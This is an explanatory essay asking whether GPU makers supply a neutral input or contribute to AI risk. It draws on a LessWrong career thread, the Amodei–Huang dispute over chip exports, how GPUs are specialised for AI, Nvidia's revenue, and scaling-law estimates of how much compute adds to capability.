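# Are GPUs a neutral input or a contribution to AI risk?

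## The question and the background it needs

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video games, and people still buy them for that, as well as for scientific simulations and systems that recommend films and products online. Since the 2010s, GPUs have also been the main hardware on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers and executives expect AI to do harm on a very large scale. If they are right, the question is whether the people who design, make, sell and finance the chips are supplying a neutral input, as a steel mill supplies steel, or contributing to the risk.

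People who worry about AI have disagreed about this for years. In 2022 a user of LessWrong, an internet forum where many regulars regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival, started a thread called *Will working here advance AGI?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a human mind can do.) The user knew software developers who did not want to speed up AGI by accident and could not tell which employers to avoid. One commenter advised them to stay away from AI and "anything AI needs", including hardware, operating systems, compilers and even bug-tracking software. The commenter made an exception for people who had already spent years learning such a trade, arguing that income brings influence. Another commenter called the exception a cop-out and said such people should donate to safety research, but added that for work as indirect as compilers, even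 1% of income would probably be enough.

A commenter called lc ranked the jobs by harm. lc put work on making AI more capable at companies that aim for AGI, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, as the worst, followed by pioneering machine-learning research at a more general company like Facebook. Next came hardware designed explicitly for machine learning, level with software tools such as PyTorch. lc placed investing in the big parent companies "somewhere deep below", along with some kinds of general computer engineering. When the questioner asked about Next Silicon, a firm whose supercomputer chips were not optimised for neural networks, one commenter guessed that 40 people going to work there was less risky than one person going into AI capability research, and that it would be safer still if nobody did either. The commenter did not explain how they arrived at 40, but the guess implies that a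 chip engineer there does contribute to the risk, though very little.

In the same thread, Logan Zoellner gave the opposite advice, to work wherever you will learn the most about machine learning. He argued that stopping AI short of the danger level would require everyone to hold back at once, and that nobody can know whether compilers, mathematics, hardware or AI art will be the field that carries AI past it. In his view, one person who abstains therefore achieves very little and gives up most careers in technology. When another commenter compared this to joining the SS to reform it, Zoellner answered that AI, like all technology, "is morally neutral", at worst a nuclear weapon and at best an enormous good. He still thought that an engineer who sees an employer do something egregiously reckless has a duty to complain, leak or do whatever else might stop it.

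Two chief executives have since had much the same argument in public. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the largest supplier of such chips, called the comparison "lunacy". NDTV's *'Lunacy'* reports both remarks. Huang later told a Stanford class that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his own children but recommends atomic bombs to nobody, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want their careers to do good, has taken a position somewhere in between. Its guide *AI hardware*, from about 2023, recommended chip companies as places to learn useful skills but warned that the work "could unintentionally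 speed up AI progress".

### From chip to working model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight. To find a neuron's value, the computer multiplies each number arriving from the previous layer by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. A layer of *m* neurons with *n* inputs each needs *m* × *n* multiplications, or 100 million per pass if both numbers are 10,000. Almost all of these multiplications can be done without the results of the others. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, has a modest number of powerful cores and does the multiplications in small batches. A GPU has thousands of simpler cores and does a large part of them at once. GPUs made for video games turned out to suit AI because games involve a similar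 problem, in which the computer can usually work out the colour of one pixel without knowing the colour of the next. 80,000 Hours quotes a 2020 analysis by Khan that put AI chips at tens to thousands of times the speed and efficiency of CPUs for this kind of work. AI chips include the GPUs that Nvidia sells to data centres and also chips with no history in graphics, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU).

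Training sets the network's weights. The developer feeds the network an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, and compares its output with the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, this first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or TPUs. The chips sit in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. The developer then refines the model for particular tasks, which takes less computing power and more human labour, and combines it with a chat window, content filters and other software to make a product.

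Once people use the product, the chips do inference, which means running the finished network on each new request without changing its weights. Since about 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing power than replying directly and makes inference more demanding than it used to seem. Developers also need chips for experiments and for generating artificial training data. Demand for chips therefore continues after training ends, and a data-centre GPU that serves customers one month can help train a new model the next.

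AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them means little. The research group Epoch AI therefore counts in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The definition in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* comes down to one line:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

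An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on short, coarse numbers, which are precise enough for much AI work. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI acknowledges that the unit is based on specification sheets, and a chip that spends part of its time waiting for data from memory will fall short of its listed peak speed. Sales figures are also uncertain because companies do not consistently publish them, and most of Epoch AI's ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

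Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. That total covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not the graphics cards in gaming computers. Nearly all of the billion people Huang mentioned must therefore own something the total leaves out.

Several industries are involved in making and supplying each of these chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. These machines cost $150 million each, according to 80,000 Hours. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture chips to other companies' designs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Nvidia, AMD, Google and others design the chips, and cloud companies install them in data centres and rent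 out their use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing power from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so the company that buys a chip is often not the one that trains a model on it.

### Which risks

"AI risk" covers several dangers, and chips may contribute to some more than others. Misuse means that a person uses AI to do harm, for instance to run frauds, break into computer networks or get help with a biological weapon. Such a person can often use an existing model and needs little hardware of their own. Loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. This worry is mainly about the most capable models, and so about the companies with the most chips. Military and geopolitical harm depends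 on how many chips each country has relative to its rivals, so the same shipment may worry Washington and reassure Beijing. An argument that chip sales don't contribute to one of these dangers may not apply to the others. Huang treats them differently. Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, reports his view that fears of an existential threat from AI are "not grounded on science". If he is right, there is no such threat for chipmakers to contribute to. Yet in the interview that NDTV covered, he called China an adversary and said he wanted the United States to win, which grants that it matters who is ahead.

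### What "neutral" can mean

Someone who calls GPUs neutral may mean that the product has many uses, that supplying it makes no difference to what happens, or that the supplier is not to blame. Huang has argued all three in 2026. He was arguing about uses when he cited the billion owners of Nvidia GPUs. Tom's Hardware adds that a product with many uses can have military ones, which is what officials mean by "dual-use" technology. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him to imagine that China used Nvidia's chips to train a model as strong as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, and that China already has plenty of that. This is an argument that the sale changes nothing, and its strength does not depend on whether GPUs have other uses. In September he told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI labs should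 not ship models they cannot control, which places the responsibility with the developer (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a man tells a shopkeeper that he plans to rob a warehouse, then buys bolt cutters from him, and his is the only shop on the island. Bolt cutters have many uses, but the robbery could not happen without this sale, and the shopkeeper is to blame for making it. Now suppose the man buys a key that opens only that warehouse, and four other shops stock the same key. The sale makes no difference to whether the robbery happens, but the key has only one use, and most people would still blame a shopkeeper who knew the plan and sold the key. Finally, suppose only this shop has the key, and instead of revealing his plan, the man shows forged ownership papers that would fool a careful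 person. The shopkeeper has done nothing wrong, although the key has only one use and the robbery could not have happened without it.

"Contribution" is also ambiguous. In the causal sense, people contribute to an outcome when their actions help bring it about. In the moral sense, they also bear some responsibility for it, which lawyers and philosophers call complicity. The deceived shopkeeper contributed only in the causal sense. The shopkeeper with four competitors is harder to classify, because his key opened the door, but the door would have been opened without him. Career advisers call this replaceability, and much of the argument about chip companies is about it.

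One participant in *Will working here advance AGI?* wanted the others to distinguish between reasons for refusing a job. Some people refuse because the job feels unclean, and others because they have estimated what their refusal would change. The commenter saw a third possible reason, which is that reckless organisations are worse off if enough skilled people decline to work for them, even where a single refusal would not have hurt them. Engineers could sign a pledge to refuse such work, so that employers could see how much talent they stood to lose. This is a reply of sorts to Zoellner, who had considered the effect of one person abstaining alone. The argument depends on enough people signing, and the commenter did not estimate how many that would take.

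The answer also depends on who is deciding. An engineer controls only their own labor, and an investor usually buys shares from another investor, so the chip company receives none of the money directly. A chip designer such as Nvidia has more influence because it chooses what to build and which customers to serve. Manufacturers such as TSMC and ASML decide whose orders to fill when capacity is short. A government can bind every supplier in its territory at once, which makes it much harder to argue that a competitor would have made the sale anyway, at least when the competitors are not abroad.

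For any of these people, the dispute breaks down into questions that call for different kinds of evidence:

- How specialised are the chips that AI developers buy, and how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from them?
- How much does additional computing power add to what AI can do?
- Who ends up using one more chip: someone who plays games, a weather service, or a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general models)?
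- What changes if one engineer, investor or supplier withdraws?
- Do more chips make the world more dangerous, or could they make it safer?
- What does a supplier have to know, or intend, before it shares the blame for what a buyer does?

The question about specialisation tests the claim that GPUs have many uses. The questions about capability, users and withdrawal test the claim that supply makes no difference, and the last question is about blame. Whether more chips raise or lower the risk matters in a different way, because a supplier can make a large difference by lowering the risk. Governments have had to act without agreement on these questions, because an official who writes an export rule has to specify which chips it covers.

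## How far GPUs are general-purpose products

A video game, a weather forecast and a chatbot all depend on the same small operation, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. To draw a scene, a GPU multiplies the coordinates of each object's corners by a grid of numbers, called a matrix, to find where they fall on the screen. Then it works out a colour for each pixel. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly updates the temperature, pressure and wind in each box from the values in the boxes around it. The calculation for one box rarely needs another box's result from the same update, so a GPU can work on many boxes at once, as it does with the pixels in a game and the artificial neurons in a chatbot.

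Nvidia's early changes to its chips made them more general. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 models from the mid-2000s to 2025. Nvidia's GPUs had separate circuits for the corners of shapes and for pixels until 2006, when the company replaced them with identical cores that could do both jobs and many others. In 2008 it added hardware for 64-bit (double-precision) numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Games don't need that many, but scientists do, and by June 2025 all five of the world's fastest supercomputers used GPUs. It would be fair to call the GPU a general-purpose calculating machine if Nvidia had stopped there, but much of what it has added since 2016 was for neural networks.

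### What Nvidia added for AI

The first addition was low-precision arithmetic. Halving the bits in each number halves the memory it takes up and roughly doubles the speed of calculation. Neural networks tolerate this well because each output depends on thousands of weights, none of which has to be exact. Low precision is often unsuitable for simulations. Clubic's *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* (2026) explains that they chain together billions of operations, so small rounding errors can build up and spoil the final result.

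In 2016 Nvidia gave its cores hardware for 16-bit numbers, and in 2017 it added Tensor Cores, units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. As Del Sozzo and colleagues describe it, a first-generation Tensor Core computed

$$D = A \times B + C$$

where each letter stands for a 4 × 4 matrix. Each of the 16 entries in the product needs four multiplications, which makes 64 multiply-and-add steps in a single tick of the chip's clock. An ordinary core does one. Later Tensor Cores take larger matrices and numbers as short as 4 bits. A layer of a neural network is a matrix multiplication, so these units can do most of the arithmetic in a large model.

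Tensor Cores have some use outside AI. Gaming cards contain them, and Nvidia's DLSS software uses them to fill in pixels and whole frames, although it does this with a neural network. Nvidia can also imitate double-precision arithmetic on Tensor Cores. For certain matrix calculations on its newest GPU, Rubin, it advertises 200 trillion double-precision operations per second with this method, compared with 33 trillion on the chip's dedicated double-precision hardware. Clubic cautions that the imitation cannot replace true double precision in every scientific program.

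Space on a chip is limited, and circuits for double precision take up room that could hold more Tensor Cores. Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026) lists native double-precision speeds of 34 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 of 2022, 37 trillion for the B200 of 2024, and 1.25 trillion for the B300 of 2025. For a simulation that depends on this kind of arithmetic, the B300 is 27 times slower than the H100, though it is newer and more expensive. The technology did not force Nvidia to make this trade-off. AMD also released a GPU in 2025, which Del Sozzo and colleagues found to be 63 times as fast as the B300 at double precision and slightly faster at 16-bit arithmetic.

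Rubin is back to 33 trillion, so Nvidia hasn't abandoned scientists. But in November 2026 it announced a separate GPU for them, Rubin HPC (high-performance computing), due in 2028. It will have more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with 28,672 in the standard Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not published the chip's double-precision speed. AMD is bringing out a rival in 2027 that it rates at 288 trillion operations, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has already chosen AMD's chip for its next supercomputer. If one design suited AI and science equally well, neither company would have much reason to make a separate chip for science.

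High-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor, is less specific to AI. Its speed comes from a very wide connection between the two. Nvidia introduced it in data-centre GPUs in 2016 and more than doubled the speed of its previous generation, from 333 to 732 gigabytes (GB) per second. Desktop cards still use a cheaper kind of memory. Running a language model requires fast memory because the chip has to read through the weights again for each new word, and a chip with slow memory spends much of its time waiting. It also requires a lot of memory, since a model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, occupies 1,000 GB. Holding it would take at least six B200s, at 192 GB each, or 32 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards, at 32 GB each, based on the memory sizes in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). But many simulations also spend their time fetching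 scattered data, so climate scientists benefit from the same memory.

A model that doesn't fit on one chip has to run on several, so the speed of the links between them matters. Developers can give each chip a slice of every layer, but the chips must then exchange partial results at every layer. Developers can also give each of several groups of chips a full copy of the model and different examples to learn from, then average the corrections after each step. Large training runs combine the two methods. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) put the links of an H100 at 900 GB per second and those of the RTX 4090, a gaming card of the same generation, at 64 GB per second. Ignoring every other delay, moving 90 GB would take a tenth of a second on the H100's links and 1.4 seconds on the RTX 4090's, and a training run repeats such exchanges constantly. Large simulations have a milder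 form of the same problem, since a chip that handles one part of the atmosphere needs data from the edges of the neighbouring parts.

Nvidia now sells whole racks that work almost as a single machine. A standard Vera Rubin rack contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs joined by Nvidia's own links (*NVIDIA Announces Rubin HPC GPU At SC26*, 2026). NVIDIA (2026) announced a version of the same platform for scientists, with up to 144 GPUs per rack, for climate modelling, fluid dynamics and quantum chemistry, and named the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany among the customers. It rated this rack at 7 exaflops for AI and 5 petaflops for native double precision, or 1,400 AI operations for every double-precision one. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance because double-precision operations are harder, but by this measure even the version for scientists is mainly an AI machine.

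These additions have improved chips for AI by more than their arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, measured by an index that includes memory and chip-to-chip links as well as arithmetic speed. Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic alone grew 2.6-fold in the same year.

### A scale of specificity

Products called "AI hardware" vary widely in how closely they are tailored to AI. The table lists them from most general to most specific.

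| Product | Uses outside AI | What fits it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers and lithography machines | Chips for phones, computers and much else | Nothing |
| Ordinary memory | Phones, cars, game consoles | Nothing |
| Gaming cards | Games, video editing, 3D design | Tensor Cores, but with little memory and slow links |
| Data-centre GPUs | Scientific simulation, data analysis | Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, fast links |
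| Google's TPUs | Few | A design built around matrix multiplication |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Hardly any | A design for running language models |

Wafers are thin silicon discs, usually 300 mm across, on which a foundry makes chips, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. A company that polishes them cannot tell whether a given disc will end up in a phone or in a data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimated that in 2022 data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of the world's high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Counting chips understates AI's share of the silicon, because AI chips are among the largest made, and the figures predate most of the AI boom. Even so, a wafer supplier can truthfully say that its product is for electronics in general.

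Some memory is general-purpose, and some is more specific to AI. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the companies that supply memory for AI chips also supply it for phones, cars and consoles. But high-bandwidth memory is a separate product, and it is the most expensive component of an AI chip. An engineer who designs it for Samsung works much closer to AI than a colleague who designs memory for phones.

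At the specific end, TPUs can't render video games, but they can run many kinds of neural networks, including those that recommend videos. OpenAI's first custom chip, Jalapeño, is more specialized. It is for inference only, and *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes a design that OpenAI developed together with its models and software. Even so, OpenAI reported that Jalapeño also performed strongly on DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, two models from Chinese developers, so it isn't tied to one company's models. A chip that only runs language models can still run them for a student, a hospital or a fraudster. A supplier can use a product's specificity to judge how likely it is to serve AI, but not how likely AI is to do harm, so someone who thinks AI is safe has no reason to prefer making wafers to making TPUs.

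### Why a gaming card is a poor substitute in large training runs

Gaming cards and data-centre GPUs are next to each other on this scale and share much of their design. The think tank IAPS compared them in *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* because the United States restricted exports of the most advanced data-centre GPUs to China but largely exempted gaming cards. The paper found that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. But it estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast by 2035.

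If those speeds are per chip, the gaming card does about three times as much training per dollar spent on chips, because it runs at a third of the speed for a tenth of the price. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) likewise called gaming cards arguably more cost-effective, but noted that major companies don't take advantage of this, for legal and practical reasons.

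In practice, a developer who uses gaming cards needs several times as many of them, along with the servers, cables, floor space and electricity to run them. Training also takes more memory than inference because it requires storing a correction for each weight as well as the weight itself, so the model has to be spread across even more cards. Each extra card adds traffic over slow links, and engineers have to write software that keeps the cards busy while they wait for data. IAPS thought these difficulties were manageable with substantial engineering effort, but a company with billions of dollars and competitors to beat will usually buy the faster chips instead.

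Nvidia's licence for its gaming-card software forbids use in data centres, and IAPS reports that Nvidia has also artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. Nvidia has a commercial motive for these restrictions, since customers who could make do with cheap cards wouldn't buy expensive ones. The boundary between the general product and the AI product is therefore partly a business decision that Nvidia could change.

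For small models, most of these obstacles disappear. A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 4 GB and fits on a laptop GPU. Because a single card holds the whole model, the slow links between cards don't matter, and the buyer gets the full benefit of the low price. IAPS judged that Chinese users were probably already running small and moderate AI workloads on gaming cards, and cited news reports of workshops that fitted the cards with extra memory. It also estimated that a determined buyer in China could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. That would have been enough to replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, but not to keep up with the most advanced models.

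New training methods could narrow the gap. Some researchers are developing algorithms that need much less communication between chips, which might one day let people pool gaming cards over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concluded that nobody yet knew how far such methods could keep pace with conventional training, or how much computing power people could pool in practice. For now, gaming cards go mostly to gamers and people who run small AI models, so selling them is more relevant to misuse than to building the most capable systems.

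### What Nvidia's sales show

Nvidia's revenue has shifted almost entirely from general-purpose products to more specialised ones. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion, about 93% of its $115.8 billion total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Of the data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion came from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI cloud providers, industrial firms and other businesses. Everything else, including gaming, falls under what Nvidia calls Edge Computing, which brought in $8.2 billion. A year earlier, gaming cards and consumer PCs made up less than 8% of revenue, according to figures in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*.

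This is hard to reconcile with the picture of Nvidia as a games company whose products happen to be useful for AI. But revenue overstates the share of data-centre GPUs in what Nvidia ships. A high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU, and most gaming cards cost less than that, so the two kinds are much closer in units sold than in revenue. Data-centre revenue also includes CPUs and networking equipment.

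Revenue figures also show where the hardware goes but not what people do with it. "Data centre" refers to a kind of building, and the GPUs inside may train a frontier model, run a bank's fraud checks or choose which video a viewer sees next. Recommendation systems use neural networks and so count as AI, but few people who fear loss of control have them in mind. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory* describes two machines built on the same platform. Vision will do open scientific and AI research, while Mission will help the US government check its nuclear weapons without live tests. Nvidia's accounts put the sale of such machines under the same heading as a sale to a company that trains chatbots. Conversely, a gaming card in a Chinese workshop may be running a language model even though the accounts list it under gaming.

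So 93% is a poor estimate of AI's share of use, and an even worse estimate of frontier developers' share. But it does show which customers Nvidia designs for. Nvidia earns thirteen times as much from data centres as from everything else, so it will favour what those customers want when it allocates chip area, as it did with the B300.

### Generators and nuclear weapons

Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* likens AI chips to generators. Once a generator is running, its manufacturer doesn't control what people power with it, whereas a utility company can raise its prices or cut off the supply. The article calls chips "value-neutral hardware that runs whatever code developers choose", and uses this point to argue against selling them to China rather than to defend chipmakers. Supporters of such sales had claimed that Chinese developers would become dependent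 on American technology. The article argues that a chip gives the seller no lasting hold over the buyer, and recommends that Washington rent out computing power or export finished models instead.

Amodei made the comparison in an interview with Bloomberg at Davos in January 2026, after the US government had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 and certain other chips to approved Chinese customers. TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* gives the rest of the sentence, which ends with "and bragging that Boeing made the casings". He seems to have been mocking the argument that the United States wins if its rivals build on American products. He chose nuclear weapons because, he said, AI models are "essentially cognition". He asked the audience to imagine 100 million people, each smarter than any Nobel Prize winner, controlled by one country. Semafor's *Anthropic*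 (2026) points out that Nvidia is a major investor in his company. Anthropic also uses Nvidia's GPUs, so Amodei must have been objecting to the buyer, since he can't have meant that the chips are weapons in anyone's hands.

Huang, who was still Nvidia's chief executive when he answered at Stanford in May 2026, took the comparison to be about the product. He called it "stupid", and added that people who start from it cannot think the rest of the matter through. (He resigned on 12 November, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports.)

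Huang's argument about the share of dangerous use is stronger for GPUs in general, since most of what people do with them is harmless, while almost everything a state can do with a nuclear weapon is a threat or a catastrophe. But nearly all of the billion owners he cited have gaming cards, and Amodei was talking about H200s, which are not consumer products. What matters to a seller is the share of dangerous use within a given shipment. Huang has said that the Chinese military will avoid American chips, just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware counters that Chinese universities with deep ties to the military industry have acquired servers with Nvidia's A100 GPUs. This shows that such buyers exist but gives little indication of how much of China's computing power they use. For loss of control, a dangerous share is difficult even to define. A fraudster's requests at least differ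 from other people's, but a model that escapes control could come out of a developer's ordinary, legal business.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on how much work lies between the product and the harm. A warhead is already a weapon, but a country that buys an H200 still needs thousands more, a building, a power supply, data, skilled staff and months of training. In a comment on the Tom's Hardware article, a reader called trica suggested that one GPU is more like "0.001% of an atomic bomb factory". That implies 100,000 GPUs per factory, which is in line with the tens or hundreds of thousands that developers use to train a leading model. This comparison is better than either Amodei's or the generator, provided one remembers that the factory mostly makes ordinary goods. Less work remains when somebody else has already done the training. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone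 can download the model and run it with a few chips and some electricity.

A company that sells a generator loses control of it, and so would a government that sold a warhead, so losing control after sale doesn't help determine which of the two a GPU more closely resembles. It also doesn't show that a product is harmless, and if the product is dangerous, it is a reason to be more careful about the buyer.

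Nvidia also stays more involved with its products than the generator comparison suggests. Its licence bars owners of gaming cards from using them in data centres. Tom's Hardware reports $32 billion in agreements that let Nvidia share in the rental income of smaller cloud companies, and $105 billion in credit support for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. Nvidia won't choose which models OpenAI runs in Ohio, but it knows who the tenant is and what the tenant does, whereas a manufacturer that sells a generator over the counter may have no idea what the buyer will power with it.

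## How much additional computing power adds to AI capability

An AI developer that buys more chips usually also hires researchers, collects data and invents better training methods, and its models improve for all these reasons. Judging what the chips contribute requires separating their effect from the others. Researchers know fairly precisely how computing power, or compute, affects a model's ability to predict text. They know less about how it affects test scores, and very little about when more compute will produce a particular dangerous skill.

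### What scaling laws predict

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that did come next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero, and one that gave the right word a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69. When developers train a series of models by the same methods with more and more compute, the loss falls along a regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

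$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and *a* and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an *L*<sub>∞</sub> of 1.9 and an α of 0.093 for its small models, and cites other estimates of α between 0.092 and 0.154.

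These exponents are small, so compute has steeply diminishing returns. If α is 0.1, ten times as much compute leaves 10<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 79%, of the removable loss, and 1% more compute removes only about 0.1% of it. Halving the removable loss takes about 1,000 times the compute. If α is 0.154, it takes only about 90 times, so a small error in α greatly changes the estimated compute needed for a large reduction in loss.

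According to Bengio and colleagues, the pattern has held while models grew by six orders of magnitude, but it is an empirical regularity and could break down beyond the range developers have tried. It also predicts only the loss, not whether a slightly lower loss reflects slightly better spelling or a new ability to find errors in a proof. Some abilities arrive suddenly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, with no gradual improvement beforehand as a warning. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

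Scores averaged over many questions change more regularly as compute increases. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by 2.2 (an increase of 0.79 in log-odds). A model that scored 50% would rise to about 69%, and one that scored 90% to about 95%. Whether the last few points matter depends on the task and can't be determined from a test score.

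Customers do not necessarily value the improvements that scaling laws predict. Bengio and colleagues mention that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws implied. OpenAI then probably used less compute to train GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of tests. This counts against the idea that the largest training run always produces the best model. Chips may still be important, however, because developers have other ways to turn compute into capability.

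### What compute does besides the final training run

AI experiments use a great deal of computing power. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher trains several models with and without the change, often at more than one size, and most such ideas yield little improvement. Bengio and colleagues report that most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to research and development.

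Developers also use compute to make training data. In mathematics and programming, a model can propose many solutions, a program can check them, and the developer can train the next model on those that pass. This works badly for fiction or strategic planning, where no program can check whether an answer is good and errors may build up from one generation of models to the next. Reinforcement learning uses similar checks, but rewards the model for correct answers during training. The model has to produce a great many attempts, so this stage of training consists largely of inference.

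After training, a developer can use more compute to get better answers by letting the model reason for longer or compare several attempts. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in compute for initial training, although the new models cost far more to run. Developers can also do the opposite and train a small model for much longer than would otherwise make sense, so that it costs less to use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a rough estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute reduces the compute needed for inference by a factor of ten.

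More chips can run more copies of an AI model, though each copy is no more capable. A company with ten times the chips can put ten times as many AI agents to work on its research, and a criminal group can run more frauds at once. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the world's chips could process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them was growing about tenfold.

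Most studies of AI progress measure only training compute, because outsiders can estimate it from a model's size and the amount of training data. They therefore miss what chips contribute outside training.

### Dividing the credit between chips and algorithms

Bengio and colleagues put the growth in training compute for the largest models at about five times a year, and the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at two to six times. An algorithm is twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same performance with half the compute. Since the two factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and compute's share of the total is

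$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 5 + \ln 3} \approx 59\%$$

if efficiency triples each year. The share is 70% if efficiency only doubles, and 47% if it grows sixfold.

The range of two to six comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The interval is wide partly because later models had both better algorithms and more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate statistically.

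Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this by comparing models that differed in compute but not in method. They first needed a common scale of ability, since most tests are soon too easy to tell the best models apart. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests, and assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's ability *A* and the test's difficulty *D*:

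$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(s\,(A - D)\big)$$

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and *s* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. If enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a computer can find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. The fitted ability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

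They then assumed that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, *A* = *k* ln *C* + *q*, where *q* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same recipe at several sizes within each family, so differences in ability should come from compute alone. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to ability, more than a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Among the most capable models, *q* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have needed *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, times as much compute. Ability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year, so on these figures better algorithms and data account for slightly more than half of the gain.

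The estimate of six is uncertain, however, because the three Llama families gave such different slopes that Ho and colleagues' full range is from 1 to 50 times a year. A value of 1 would mean that algorithms contribute nothing, while 50 would mean that they contribute far more than chips. The estimate also relies on only four models from each family, all made by one company.

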